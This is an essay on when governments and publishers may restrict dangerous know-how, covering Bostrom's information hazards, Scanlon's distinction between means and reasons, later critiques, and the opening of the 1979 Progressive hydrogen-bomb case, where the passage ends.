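# Restricting dangerous know-how when the harm depends on what recipients choose to do

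## The question and the terms it needs

Some accurate information, such as how to build a bomb, break into a computer system or make a virus spread more readily, makes it easier to hurt people. Governments, journals, funders and companies sometimes try to keep such information from the public, and philosophers, lawyers and scientists disagree about when they should. Much of the disagreement arises because the information causes harm only if someone reads it, decides to act on it, and succeeds.

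One writer might publish a pamphlet arguing that readers ought to attack a railway depot, and another might publish a leaflet explaining how to carry out the attack, without offering any opinion. Either publication leads to harm only if a reader chooses it, and that free decision is the intervening choice. The first writer supplies reasons, which means trying to convince someone that an act is worth doing. The second supplies means, which are information or tools that make someone able, or better able, to do it. Real documents often contain both. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh cites a text on arson by the radical environmentalists of the Earth Liberation Front, who advertised both its "politics and practicalities".

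The obvious objection to restricting either paper is that the reader who chooses the attack is to blame for it, so the law should pursue the reader, not the author. A commenter on the computer-security blog Schneier on Security (2005) made a practical version of this objection in reply to Volokh's work, arguing that police prevent crimes by investigating criminals and that a growing list of official secrets is no substitute. A more principled version is that a state that bans a book for its message fails to respect readers, because it treats adults like children who cannot make up their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Freedom of Speech* identifies this idea as the basis of one family of free-speech theories, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his own theory on it in 1972.

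The objection may be right about blame without settling whether restriction is legitimate. An attacker can be fully guilty while the person who knowingly equipped him has also done wrong. Much law also aims to prevent injuries, not only to assign guilt for them, and the prospect of prison does little to stop an attacker who expects to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists telling a murderer where to find his victim among the kinds of speech that a state may restrict without controversy. The murderer's choice comes between that speech and the harm, just as the reader's choice does with the leaflet. So an intervening choice is not enough to make a restriction illegitimate.

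That example is a limited guide to publishing, because the informer speaks to one man whose intentions he knows, whereas the leaflet's author addresses strangers, nearly all of whom will do nothing with the information. Volokh puts speech to known criminals in a class of "virtually no-value" speech, but he gives far more room to dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Novelists want their crimes to be realistic, engineers need to know where a security system fails, and citizens weighing a new criminal law may need to know how people commit the crime. Restricting this information to keep it from the few who would misuse it also keeps it from these readers.

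Respect for readers counts more strongly against seizing the pamphlet than against seizing the leaflet. A censor who seizes the pamphlet takes over part of the reader's own reasoning about what to do. Seizing the leaflet leaves readers free to think what they like about the attack, and Volokh, in a passage quoted by the commenter on Schneier on Security, observed that such information helps people commit acts they probably already want to commit. Withholding instructions still harms an interest that free speech protects, because readers have an interest in learning how best to pursue their goals as well as which goals to choose. But arguing back, the usual alternative to censorship, works only against the pamphlet, because a critic can rebut the case for the attack but can't refute correct instructions.

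A publisher faces an easier decision than a legislature, because an editor who declines the leaflet sends nobody to jail and leaves its author free to print it elsewhere. A risk too uncertain to justify a law may therefore still justify refusing to publish.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the problem its standard name in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The second half of the definition covers the leaflet, because an agent who is enabled to cause harm still decides whether to do so. The definition excludes falsehoods and commands, however harmful, so a dictator's order to invade is not an information hazard. It also excludes most of the pamphlet, because exhortation is not true information, although any facts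 the pamphlet's author cites may qualify.

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted. Four of his types matter most for know-how, and a school exam can illustrate all four.

- A data hazard comes from specific details. Someone posts the answer key the night before the examination.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without the details. A pupil mentions that the teacher reuses old questions, and classmates who are willing to do the work can find out the rest for themselves.
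- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already available. The old papers have sat in the library for years, and a notice asking pupils not to consult them sends half the class there.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. A popular older pupil passes without studying, and younger ones take up the habit without anyone having recommended it.

The type of hazard affects what a restriction can achieve. An editor can reduce a data hazard by cutting the details out of an article. Cutting details does little about an idea hazard, because a prepared reader needs only the general idea, and sometimes only the news that somebody has succeeded. With an attention hazard, trying to suppress the idea may do the damage, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding it learns that it is worth pursuing. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former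 British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Attention hazards also complicate a common defence of publication, that the material was already public. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to infer that repeating public information can do no further harm. Someone looking for a way to cause damage faces many possibilities, most of them poor, and a writer who picks out the promising ones saves that person a long search. But if gathering public facts can be hazardous, so can much ordinary journalism and safety research, including research meant to warn people, and a rule against all of it would be hard to accept.

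Calling something an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should suppress it. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but left aside how common those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, partly because ignorance is also dangerous. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote of secrecy in national security that many insiders get their power chiefly from access to classified material. Such people are poorly placed to judge whether publishing the material would be dangerous, but they are often the only ones who have read it.

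### The forms restriction can take

People who argue about "restricting" know-how often mean different measures. These measures differ in who decides, when the decision takes effect, and what burden they place on the author. An argument strong enough to justify one measure may be far too weak to justify another.

Prior restraint is a legal order or licensing rule that stops publication before it happens. Volokh cites an example from American patent law, under which the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret on the ground that disclosure would damage national security. Private parties also ask courts for such orders. A lock company once sought an injunction against manuals that helped people make keys for some of its locks, but a federal appeals court refused it.

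Later punishment lets an author publish, but the author may then be prosecuted. The public gets to see the material, and a court judges the published words rather than a prediction about them. Outcomes can still be hard to foresee. Volokh's survey includes American appeals court decisions from 1978 and 1985 that upheld convictions for advice on evading taxes, and one from 1983 that held that the Constitution protects such speech.

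Civil liability arises when an injured person sues for damages. The state need not have judged the publication beforehand, and the author need not have meant any harm. Several American courts have allowed claims against newspapers that unintentionally made it easier for a criminal to find a witness by printing the witness's name. The prospect of a large award may deter a publisher as much as a fine would. Because nobody can be sure in advance what a jury will think, it may also deter lawful publications.

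The remaining measures need not involve a court. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, such as requiring researchers to submit certain results for review before publishing, or it can decline to fund a line of work. Bostrom mentions this last option, investing less in finding and spreading certain kinds of information, as an alternative to suppressing what people have already found. A researcher who dislikes the terms can look for money elsewhere, though this may be hard in an expensive field.

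Refusal by a journal or company is a private decision not to carry something. A common view in public debate is that private hosts may publish whatever they like, much as a newspaper chooses its opinion pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view that the largest internet platforms are public forums, which would give them a duty to respect their users' speech. The dispute matters more as fewer companies control the channels. An author refused by one journal can try another, but if every major host refuses, the effect is close to a legal ban, even though no legislature has passed one.

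Tiered access means publishing the general finding while giving the sensitive details or capabilities only to vetted recipients. It is meant to keep most of the benefit of openness, and it suits data hazards, where the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. If the general finding is itself the hazard, publishing it already gives away the dangerous part. Someone must also vet the recipients, which raises a milder form of Kantrowitz's worry about insiders again.

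### Where the law starts

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint. In 1971 the federal government asked them to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), holding that any system of prior restraint comes to the Court under a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

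The justices in the majority disagreed about what would have been enough to justify an order against publication. Justices Black and Douglas thought that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, never allowed such orders. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justice Stewart believed that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosure would surely bring direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Brennan's comparison goes back to a 1931 decision in which the Court named the sailing dates of troopships as something a government might stop a newspaper from printing in wartime. Printing a sailing date leads to an attack only if an enemy commander reads it and chooses to act, so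 even the textbook exception to the presumption against such orders involves an intervening choice. The exception is distinctive because that choice is nearly certain and would come soon.

Justice White added that a government that cannot justify an injunction against publication may still be able to prosecute the publisher afterward, because the two measures require different justifications. Much later argument depends on this distinction. He noted that Congress refused in 1917 to give the president wartime powers to control what newspapers published, but that the same legislators seemed to have little doubt that an editor who published certain military secrets could go to prison.

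The main American rule for the pamphlet comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to a rally and spoken on film of possible "revengeance" against the national government. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is both directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action and likely to do so. The pamphlet about the railway depot would nearly always be protected under this test, since a reader who takes it home has time to think and to hear the other side, but the same words shouted to an armed crowd at the depot gates might not be.

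The test's implications for the leaflet are much less clear. Its author urges nothing, and a reader might wait a year before using it. The leaflet could therefore enjoy at least as much protection as the pamphlet. Another possible reading is that the Court designed the test for advocacy, where delay gives other speakers a chance to reply, and that it has little to do with instructions, which delay does not weaken. The opinion offers some support for this second reading by distinguishing the abstract teaching that violence is morally justified from "preparing a group for violent action". Practical training looks more like preparation than like abstract teaching. But the remark concerned a group, and a leaflet goes to whoever picks it up.

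Volokh wrote in 2004 that the Supreme Court had never squarely confronted the general question of speech that helps criminals commit crimes. Lower courts have had to answer parts of it. In a ruling excerpted on a law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution does not protect someone who passes bomb-making information to a person he knows intends to use it for a crime. The judges reasoned that such help is part of the crime itself. An essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) proposes that courts stop sorting speech by the offence that prosecutors choose to charge and instead look for serious social harm, actual or obviously threatened, in every crime committed by speaking, not only in incitement and threats.

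European law applies one broad test where American law has several separate rules. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression only if the restriction is provided for by law, serves a listed aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. A Council of Europe guide explains that a necessary restriction is one that responds proportionately to a pressing social need. The European Court of Human Rights adds, in its *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025), that courts must read the exceptions to freedom of expression strictly and that the need for any restriction must be shown convincingly.

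This scheme has no separate presumption against prior restraint, though the European Court is wary of such restraint. In *Observer and Guardian v The United Kingdom* (1991), British newspapers challenged orders that kept them from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*. The Court called for "the most careful scrutiny" of such measures, particularly where the press is concerned, because news is perishable and even a short delay may deprive it of its value. That reason carries less weight for technical instructions, which will usually be as useful next year as they are today, to both honest and malicious readers.

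## Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe and the difference between means and reasons

The leaflet that explains an attack and the pamphlet that recommends one are simplified from a pair of cases in T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Scanlon asked why a state that respects free expression should tolerate harmful speech when it would not tolerate other conduct that did the same damage. He doubted that it was enough to answer that the harm came from speech, and he used an example to show why.

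Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who finds a way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could obviously stop the inventor from handing out free samples of the gas in aerosol cans, and just as obviously stop him from printing the recipe on handbills or broadcasting it on television. Either way, the inventor greatly increases people's power to hurt one another, and Scanlon saw no reason to excuse him for doing it with words.

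Scanlon then imagined political propaganda so effective that it would weaken the government's authority and leave everyone in as much danger as the recipe would. He also imagined a theological tract that would cause a schism and a civil war. Even if an observer could predict these results as reliably as the recipe's, Scanlon thought the state could not justify banning either work by pointing to the deaths. In all these cases people die only because others choose to kill them, so the intervening choice cannot explain why the state may ban the recipe but not the propaganda. The size of the harm cannot explain it either, because Scanlon made the harms comparable.

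For Scanlon, the difference lies in how the words lead to the act. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* quote the passage in which he separates expression that moves people "by pointing out what they take to be good reasons for action" from expression that leads to action in other ways. His main example of another way is giving people the means to do what they already wanted to do.

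### The Millian Principle

Scanlon turned this distinction into a rule about how a state may justify its laws, and named it the Millian Principle after John Stuart Mill. The rule picks out two kinds of harm that would not have happened without some act of expression. A state may not use either kind as any part of its justification for legally restricting that expression:

- (a) harm to people that consists in their coming to hold false beliefs because of the expression;
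- (b) the harmful results of acts that people perform because of the expression, where the expression contributed merely by leading them to believe, or making them more inclined to believe, that the acts were worth performing.

The word "merely" in clause (b) leaves the recipe unprotected. The inventor's handbill enables a reader who already wants to kill to do so, even if it convinces no one that killing is worthwhile. A legislator may therefore count the resulting deaths as a reason to restrict it.

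The principle does not give any publication complete immunity. A city may stop a man from reading a revolutionary tract through a loudspeaker at midnight because he is keeping people awake, but not because his listeners might agree with him. The state also may not automatically ban whatever the principle leaves unprotected. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, a reply to the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Scanlon (2011) recalls that his early theory included three further tests. A policy had to balance the value of the expression properly against other social goods, distribute access to the means of expression fairly, and respect special rights, particularly political ones. A chemist who needed the inventor's recipe for research could object to a ban under the first test. But she would have to show that the recipe's value justified the danger, whereas the tract's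 author would not have to show that his arguments were worth the deaths they might lead to.

Mill's own defence of free speech was more open to exceptions than Scanlon's. He argued that suppression tends to hide truths and leaves people unable to defend even their correct opinions. MIT OpenCourseWare points out that this argument depends on empirical premises about the effects of suppression, and that in a particular case security might outweigh the value of spreading true beliefs. Scanlon wanted a limit on the state that would hold even if a censor correctly predicted that a tract would do more harm than good.

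### Why a reader's judgment supersedes reasons but not tools

Scanlon supported the distinction with an example in which a man tells a sane adult that he ought to rob a particular bank and argues that the bank deserves it. If the listener then robs the bank, Scanlon thought, the law could not hold the speaker responsible. But if the speaker also supplies the key to the bank or the combination to the safe, the law may treat him as an accomplice.

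Scanlon reasoned that a person who acts on an argument has first judged it good enough. The robber's judgment supersedes the speaker's contribution, because he acts on a conclusion he has made his own. His judgment does not supersede the safe's combination in the same way, because he still needs the right numbers to open it after he has made up his mind.

The robbery may depend on the speaker's arguments too, since without them the listener might have stayed at home. So Scanlon's point concerns whose decision the robbery is, not whether arguments have any effect, and some people will doubt that it settles who deserves more blame. MIT OpenCourseWare asks whether we really think the adviser is less responsible than the driver of the getaway car. If the adviser spent months talking a reluctant man into the crime, and any of a dozen people could have driven the car, the adviser may seem worse.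 But Scanlon did not need to rank them, because he claimed only that the law may not treat a person as a party to the crime merely for communicating persuasive reasons.

He also denied that the case for restricting the recipe depends on holding its author responsible for the murders. He used ideas about legal responsibility to make the distinction plausible, but a harm can justify restricting an act even if the person who performs it would not be responsible for the harm. Health officials, for example, may quarantine a traveller who caught an infectious disease through no fault of his own. A state may likewise stop the handbills without claiming that the inventor shares the guilt for the murders. This is even clearer for authors who, unlike the misanthropic inventor, publish for good reasons.

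None of this yet explains why a state should have to allow dangerous arguments. Scanlon based his explanation on a four-step account of legitimate government.

1. A state has only those powers that its citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational agents.
2. To count herself autonomous, a citizen has to treat the final decision about her beliefs as her own, and to judge for herself how strong the reasons for and against an act are. This is a weak condition, because she can meet it while the state coerces her, and she may even agree that she ought to obey.
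3. If she allowed the state to suppress views in order to protect her from false beliefs, she would have to rely on officials to decide which views were false. She would have given up her own judgment, so she could not grant the state this power. Clause (a) follows.
4. When the state forbids an act, she can still ask whether she ought to obey. If the state could also suppress arguments for disobeying because they might convince her, it would control the grounds on which she answered. She could not grant this power either, and clause (b) follows.

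Banning the recipe does not give the state this kind of control because, like seizing the leaflet, it takes no argument away from her.

MIT OpenCourseWare raises the objection that Scanlon exaggerates the threat to autonomy, because everyone makes decisions without full information, and a woman who never came across a particular tract has not lost her autonomy. It notes that Scanlon could reply that the threat comes from the principle the state uses to justify its interference, not from the gap in her knowledge. As an autonomous person, she can't accept a state that decides what she may read based on what it wants her to conclude.

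This reply also explains why the inventor's readers cannot demand the recipe in the name of autonomy. *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) quotes Scanlon as insisting that his argument limits the authority of governments and does not establish a right to every piece of information someone needs for a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principle in legal terms as an immunity, meaning the state lacks the power to make certain laws, rather than a claim that a citizen holds against others. If Scanlon had based the principle on a right to useful information, he would have found it much harder to exclude the recipe.

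### An illustration with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how much people must accept if they adopt Scanlon's distinction. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of readers able to act on a publication, times the share of them willing to attack, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. A recipe mainly raises the chance of success, while a pamphlet mainly raises the share who are willing. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study. They assume 1,000,000 able readers, one in a million of whom is already willing to attack before reading anything, and a 1% chance of success.

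| Publication | Willing readers | Chance of success | Expected attacks | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Pamphlet that doubles the willing share | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pamphlet that raises the willing share to one in a thousand | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | about 10 |

The recipe causes nineteen times as much harm as the weaker pamphlet, but the stronger pamphlet causes more than fifty times as much harm as the recipe. A pamphlet that raised the willing share to twenty in a million would cause exactly as much harm as the recipe. The distinction between means and reasons therefore cannot depend on the size of the harm, and anyone who accepts Scanlon's principle must sometimes let the state restrict the less harmful publication while forbidding it to restrict the more harmful one on the same ground.

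If pamphlets as effective as the stronger one are very rare, while good instructions reliably help people who want to use them, legislators have a practical reason to worry more about recipes. But this argument is different from Scanlon's, and it would fail whenever the evidence showed that a particular writer was unusually persuasive. To set this kind of argument aside, Scanlon supposed that the propaganda was as predictably dangerous as the recipe.

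Restricting means also seems to have a practical advantage, because the factors multiply. If nobody has the recipe, the pamphlet that doubles the willing share adds 0.01 attacks. If everyone has it, the same pamphlet adds 0.20, because the newly willing reader has a 20% chance of success. Tolerating the pamphlet therefore adds only a twentieth as many attacks in a society that keeps the recipe scarce. Scanlon did not argue this way, but the point should appeal to people who want strong protection for dangerous opinions, since that protection is easier to maintain where few people can act on them.

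### Facts that are both reasons and means

A true statement can give the same reader both a reason to act and the means to do it. MIT OpenCourseWare asks how Scanlon would classify someone who tells a robber that a certain bank has lax security. The lax security is a reason to choose that bank, and knowing about it also helps the robber get in.

The notes suggest drawing the line instead between pointing out a person's reasons and affecting them. A blackmailer affects his victim's reasons, because he creates the danger that the victim has to avoid. But the bank's security was lax before anyone mentioned it, so the informer only points out a fact. The same is true of the inventor, because the chemistry worked before he discovered it. Handing his neighbours a can of gas would change their circumstances, but his recipe tells them something that was already true. If mentioning existing facts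 counts as pointing out reasons, the recipe would have to be treated like the tract, which is the result Scanlon wanted to avoid.

His original wording handles the bank case more easily, because the principle applies to justifications for restricting speech and doesn't require sorting the statements themselves. Suppose a legislature forbids security guards to reveal weaknesses in the banks they protect. Under the principle, it may defend the law by citing robbers who have already decided to steal and are looking for a way in, but not by citing people who would hear about the weaknesses and conclude that robbery was worthwhile. Officials could not separate the two groups in practice, but they would not usually need to, because the danger from the determined robbers would be enough to justify the law.

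News that an act is easy is a harder case. Suppose a journalist truthfully reports that anyone can make nerve gas in a kitchen, but leaves out the method. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. A reader who had given up on the plan as impossible may start searching for a method, and the report has then helped her much as a tool would. Another reader, who was undecided, may conclude that an attack is now worth trying, and clause (b) seems to prevent the state from counting what he does against the report. A campaigner for stricter control of chemicals would need to publish the same report. If the state suppressed it, voters would lose grounds for judging a political question. They would lose much less if the state suppressed only the recipe, because they could still know that a method exists.

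A full recipe can also change a reader's mind. Suppose the recipe in the illustration raises the chance of success to 20% and one further reader becomes willing because the attack now looks easy. Expected attacks rise to 0.40, and half of them come from the new recruit. He acted because he came to believe the attack was worth performing, so a strict defender of autonomy might say the state should not count his attacks as a reason to restrict the recipe. But the recipe also equipped him, so it did not contribute "merely" by changing his beliefs, and on Scanlon's wording a legislator may count both readers. This seems the better reading, since the principle protects a person's weighing of reasons, not his ability to carry out whatever he decides.

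Godfrey-Smith finds it notable that Scanlon needed "some footwork" to deal with the nerve-gas case at all, and thinks that military secrets raise a related problem. Scanlon did choose the wording of clause (b) to exclude recipes, so it is partly fair to suspect him of writing an exception into his principle to get rid of an awkward example. The exception would be more worrying if it applied only to nerve gas, but the same wording also covers the man who supplies the safe's combination and the gang leader who gives orders, neither of whom merely offers reasons.

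### What Scanlon gave up and what remains

Scanlon abandoned much of the 1972 theory within a decade. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he argued that the Millian Principle has implausible consequences. A state that had to ignore the harm of false beliefs would find it hard to justify a law against deceptive advertising. If it also had to ignore what people do once they are persuaded, it would find it hard to justify keeping cigarette advertisements off television. He also asked why society should accept unlimited harm so that expression can flourish, as long as the harm is of the kinds listed in the principle. The 1972 paper had already left some room for exceptions, since, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Scanlon conceded that something might in some circumstances outweigh the value of having a just state.

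In the 1979 essay Scanlon also rejected the foundation of his argument, its general appeal to autonomy. He returned to the subject in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), where he complains that writers use "autonomy" to mean several things, including a capacity to make good decisions and a freedom from interference. In 1972 he had meant that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs. He came to think that this idea, too, was "implausibly broad" as a general limit on how a state may justify its laws, because it would apply to an advertisement for a fake medicine as much as to a political speech. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, a reply to the free-speech theorist C. Edwin Baker, he describes his early theory as "mistaken in important respects", though he still prefers theories based on autonomy to their main rivals, which base free speech on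 democracy.

Scanlon replaced autonomy with the interests of three groups. People who want to express themselves have an interest in being able to do so, audiences have an interest in access to information and opinion, and bystanders are affected by speech even if they neither produce it nor want to hear it. In his reply to Shiffrin, he adds that the strength of these interests varies with the subject, and that a theory should consider what governments are likely to do with a power to regulate.

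This approach still strongly protects political argument. Scanlon agrees that in public debate about how people should govern themselves, the state may not restrict speech on the ground that listeners might come to believe something false. He argues that citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about these questions, and that a government with this power would clearly threaten that interest. He now bases this limit on how best to protect people's interests, whereas he previously derived it from the idea of an autonomous citizen. A stranger who tries to convince someone that a private act of revenge is worthwhile might receive less protection than someone who writes a political tract, although the 1972 principle treated them alike.

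Neither the reply to Shiffrin nor the essay on autonomy and democracy returns to the inventor, but their method seems to support a ban on his handbills. The inventor has little reason to need a mass audience for his recipe, few people in that audience have much reason to want it, and bystanders have a very strong interest in not being gassed. The likely behaviour of governments also favours a ban. Scanlon suggested in the 1979 essay that states can regulate deceptive advertising more safely than political claims, partly because advertising has clearer tests of truth and partly because governments are less partisan about competition between firms than about political or religious disputes. The recipe is similar, since a chemist can check whether it works and no political party gains an advantage if fewer people own it. The comparison is weaker when the information concerns a government's own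 weapons or mistakes, because officials may then want secrecy for their own sake.

Scanlon's later view still allows the state to restrict the recipe, but for a different reason. In 1972 he drew a fixed line that left the recipe unprotected, although the state still had to weigh its value against the danger. On the later view, protection for both recipes and propaganda depends on the interests at stake, and a recipe that many people needed for medicine or industry might deserve considerable protection.

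Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. He defends a version of the 1972 view that drops Scanlon's demanding, Kantian account of the state and applies to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws. Its central idea is that making up one's mind has a special status, and that people should protect the discussions through which they do it. He answers the example of deceptive advertising by treating commerce as a special setting with stricter duties of honesty. He admits that balancing is hard to exclude altogether without Scanlon's foundations, but he wants to resist it case by case as far as possible, partly because he doesn't much trust the people who would do it.

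Godfrey-Smith's version has its own difficulty with the recipe. It begins with speech that coerces no one and leaves listeners' choices intact, and a recipe fits that description as well as an argument does. He can still deny the recipe protection, because he protects such speech for its role in forming beliefs, and step-by-step instructions contribute little to anyone's view of whether to kill. That is usually true, but an engineer deciding whether a safety rule is adequate may need those exact steps to form a view.

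### Strauss and the persuasion principle

In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), the legal scholar David Strauss defended Scanlon's protection for speech that gives people reasons as a rule in its own right. Under his persuasion principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the government may not suppress speech because it is "likely to persuade people to do something that the government considers harmful". Strauss compares breaking this rule to telling a lie. A liar gives someone false premises to control what she concludes, and a censor who removes an argument because it might convince her is trying to do the same. This helps explain why Strauss does not extend the same protection to lies. On the same reasoning, the nerve-gas recipe is unprotected, since a state can withhold instructions without trying to influence what anyone thinks about murder.

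The best reply to Strauss starts from the same concern for autonomy. As Robert Amdur argued against Scanlon in 1980, autonomous citizens want to hear a wide range of views, but they also do not want to be murdered by people a speaker has incited. The philosopher Susan Brison asked in 1998 why respect for autonomy should forbid interference with speech when it does not forbid interference in other areas of life. Strauss's supporters can say that the state should protect potential victims by stopping the attackers, which is a good answer when the police have a realistic chance of doing so. When the police do not, his supporters have to explain why the listeners' interest in hearing the argument should outweigh the victims' interest in staying alive, and the comparison with lying does not explain it.

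### Howard's case against dangerous persuasion

The political philosopher Jeffrey Howard, in *Dangerous Speech* (2019), draws the conclusion that Strauss wants to avoid. People have a moral duty not to expose others to serious and unjustified danger. Someone who hands a knife to an angry man breaks that duty, even though the man decides whether to use it. Howard argues that someone who urges the man to attack can break the same duty. The man's decision comes before the injury in both cases, so if it doesn't excuse the person who gave him the knife, it doesn't excuse the person who urged him to attack. Listeners also have no strong claim to hear speech that urges them to violate other people's rights, since they already have a duty not to violate them.

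If Howard is right, working through readers' judgment is not enough to give the stronger pamphlet in the illustration moral protection. His argument does not affect the case for restricting the recipe, but it removes a seemingly odd consequence of Scanlon's view, that the state must ignore ten attacks in one case while it may act to prevent a fraction of an attack in the other.

A defender of the 1972 view can reply that officials would have to decide which acts readers may consider performing. In the United States before the Civil War, a writer who urged readers to shelter people escaping from slavery was urging them to break federal law. Howard can say that this writer did nothing wrong, because sheltering someone from slavery violates nobody's rights. But the officials who enforced the laws protecting slavery would also have enforced a ban on dangerous persuasion. A citizen who wanted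 to know whether those laws deserved obedience would have had to rely on the officials' judgment about which arguments she could read, and Scanlon thought an autonomous citizen could not accept that.

Howard's theory can take account of much of this, because he separates a moral duty from a law that enforces it. He distinguishes two kinds of proportionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A restriction is narrowly proportionate if the people it targets are liable to bear the burdens it places on them, for example because they had a duty not to speak as they did. Even then, the burdens can be too great, as they would be if a state executed people for hate speech. A restriction is widely proportionate if the state can also justify the unintended burdens on everyone else, such as when officials misuse a vague law or people with something legitimate to say keep quiet. If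 these burdens are too great, the state may have to leave some harmful speech legal, or even give people a legal right to do what they have a moral duty not to do.

These practical concerns may justify keeping much of Scanlon's distinction in law, even if Howard has refuted it as a moral distinction. A legislature can identify a recipe for nerve gas by what the recipe produces. It can identify dangerous persuasion only by predicting how readers will respond to an opinion, and a government that dislikes the opinion will be tempted to predict the worst. But the difference is one of degree. A law against "information useful to terrorists" could cover a train timetable, so it would give officials nearly as much discretion as a law against dangerous ideas.

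### Free choices and causal chains

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offer a different argument that the reader's choice protects the author. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they found that lawyers and ordinary speakers normally treat a free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the causal chain. If a man drops a lit cigarette and a stranger then deliberately pours petrol on the embers, most people would say that the stranger caused the fire. Lawyers call the stranger's act an intervening act. By the same reasoning, the murderer who uses the nerve gas, rather than the inventor, causes the deaths.

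This doctrine cannot support Scanlon's distinction, because the murderer acts just as freely after reading a recipe as he would after reading propaganda. If the murderer's free choice made restriction illegitimate, the law could not stop the inventor from publishing the recipe either. People who want to protect all published information might welcome that result, but they would also have to explain why the law may stop the inventor from handing out cans of gas, since the recipients choose freely too.

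The law does not always require causation to hold one person accountable for helping another. The criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish argued in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that the rules on accomplices exist largely because lawyers do not regard one person as the cause of another's free acts. Under those rules, the man who supplies the safe's combination is liable because he knowingly helped with the robbery, whether or not he caused it. Hart and Honoré wrote "normally" because a free act does not excuse a person whose duty was to guard against it. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely.

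Most authors have not promised anyone to guard against misuse, and most do not know of a particular reader who plans a crime, so neither of these rules would apply to them directly. Scanlon's point about responsibility is the stronger reply to Hart and Honoré. Their doctrine helps decide whom to blame or charge after harm has occurred, whereas a legislature considering the handbills wants to know how to prevent it.

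That reply leaves the state with a very wide power, so the doctrine of intervening acts still has some force. If the state may restrict anything that makes a crime easier, regardless of who would cause the crime, then it could restrict kitchen knives, road maps and chemistry textbooks. The doctrine would protect all of these by tracing harm only to the person who freely chose it. Anyone who rejects the doctrine needs another way to distinguish the textbook from the recipe. The obvious way is to compare how much each adds to what dangerous readers can already do, and how much everyone else would lose without it.

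## The hydrogen-bomb article of 1979

In March 1979, the US government asked a court to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The court had to weigh what the article would add against what readers would lose without it, and it granted the order. Judge Robert Warren wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that he knew of no earlier prior restraint of this kind in the country's history.

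### What Howard Morland wanted to show

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons production. He and the managing editor, Samuel Day, hoped that making the subject less mysterious would lead to more critical debate about the weapons and make disarmament more likely. Morland persuaded a congressman, Ronald Dellums, to send the Department of Energy some questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

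Morland spent six months working out the design of the bomb. He toured weapons plants and interviewed employees with the department's permission, usually after telling them who he was and what he wanted. He had no security clearance and never had access to classified weapons documents, although someone may have let a classified idea slip in conversation. His only scientific training was five undergraduate courses, taken for an economics degree. The magazine meant his success to show that secrecy was not protecting the country and was keeping citizens out of a debate that concerned them.

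George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. When a student showed him a draft of Morland's article, he urged the editors not to print it. After they dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. Day also sent the department a copy and asked it to check the article's accuracy. Officials told him that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them so that the rest could appear. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

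### A secret from the moment of writing

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and revised in 1954. The Act defines restricted data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Nobody may disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

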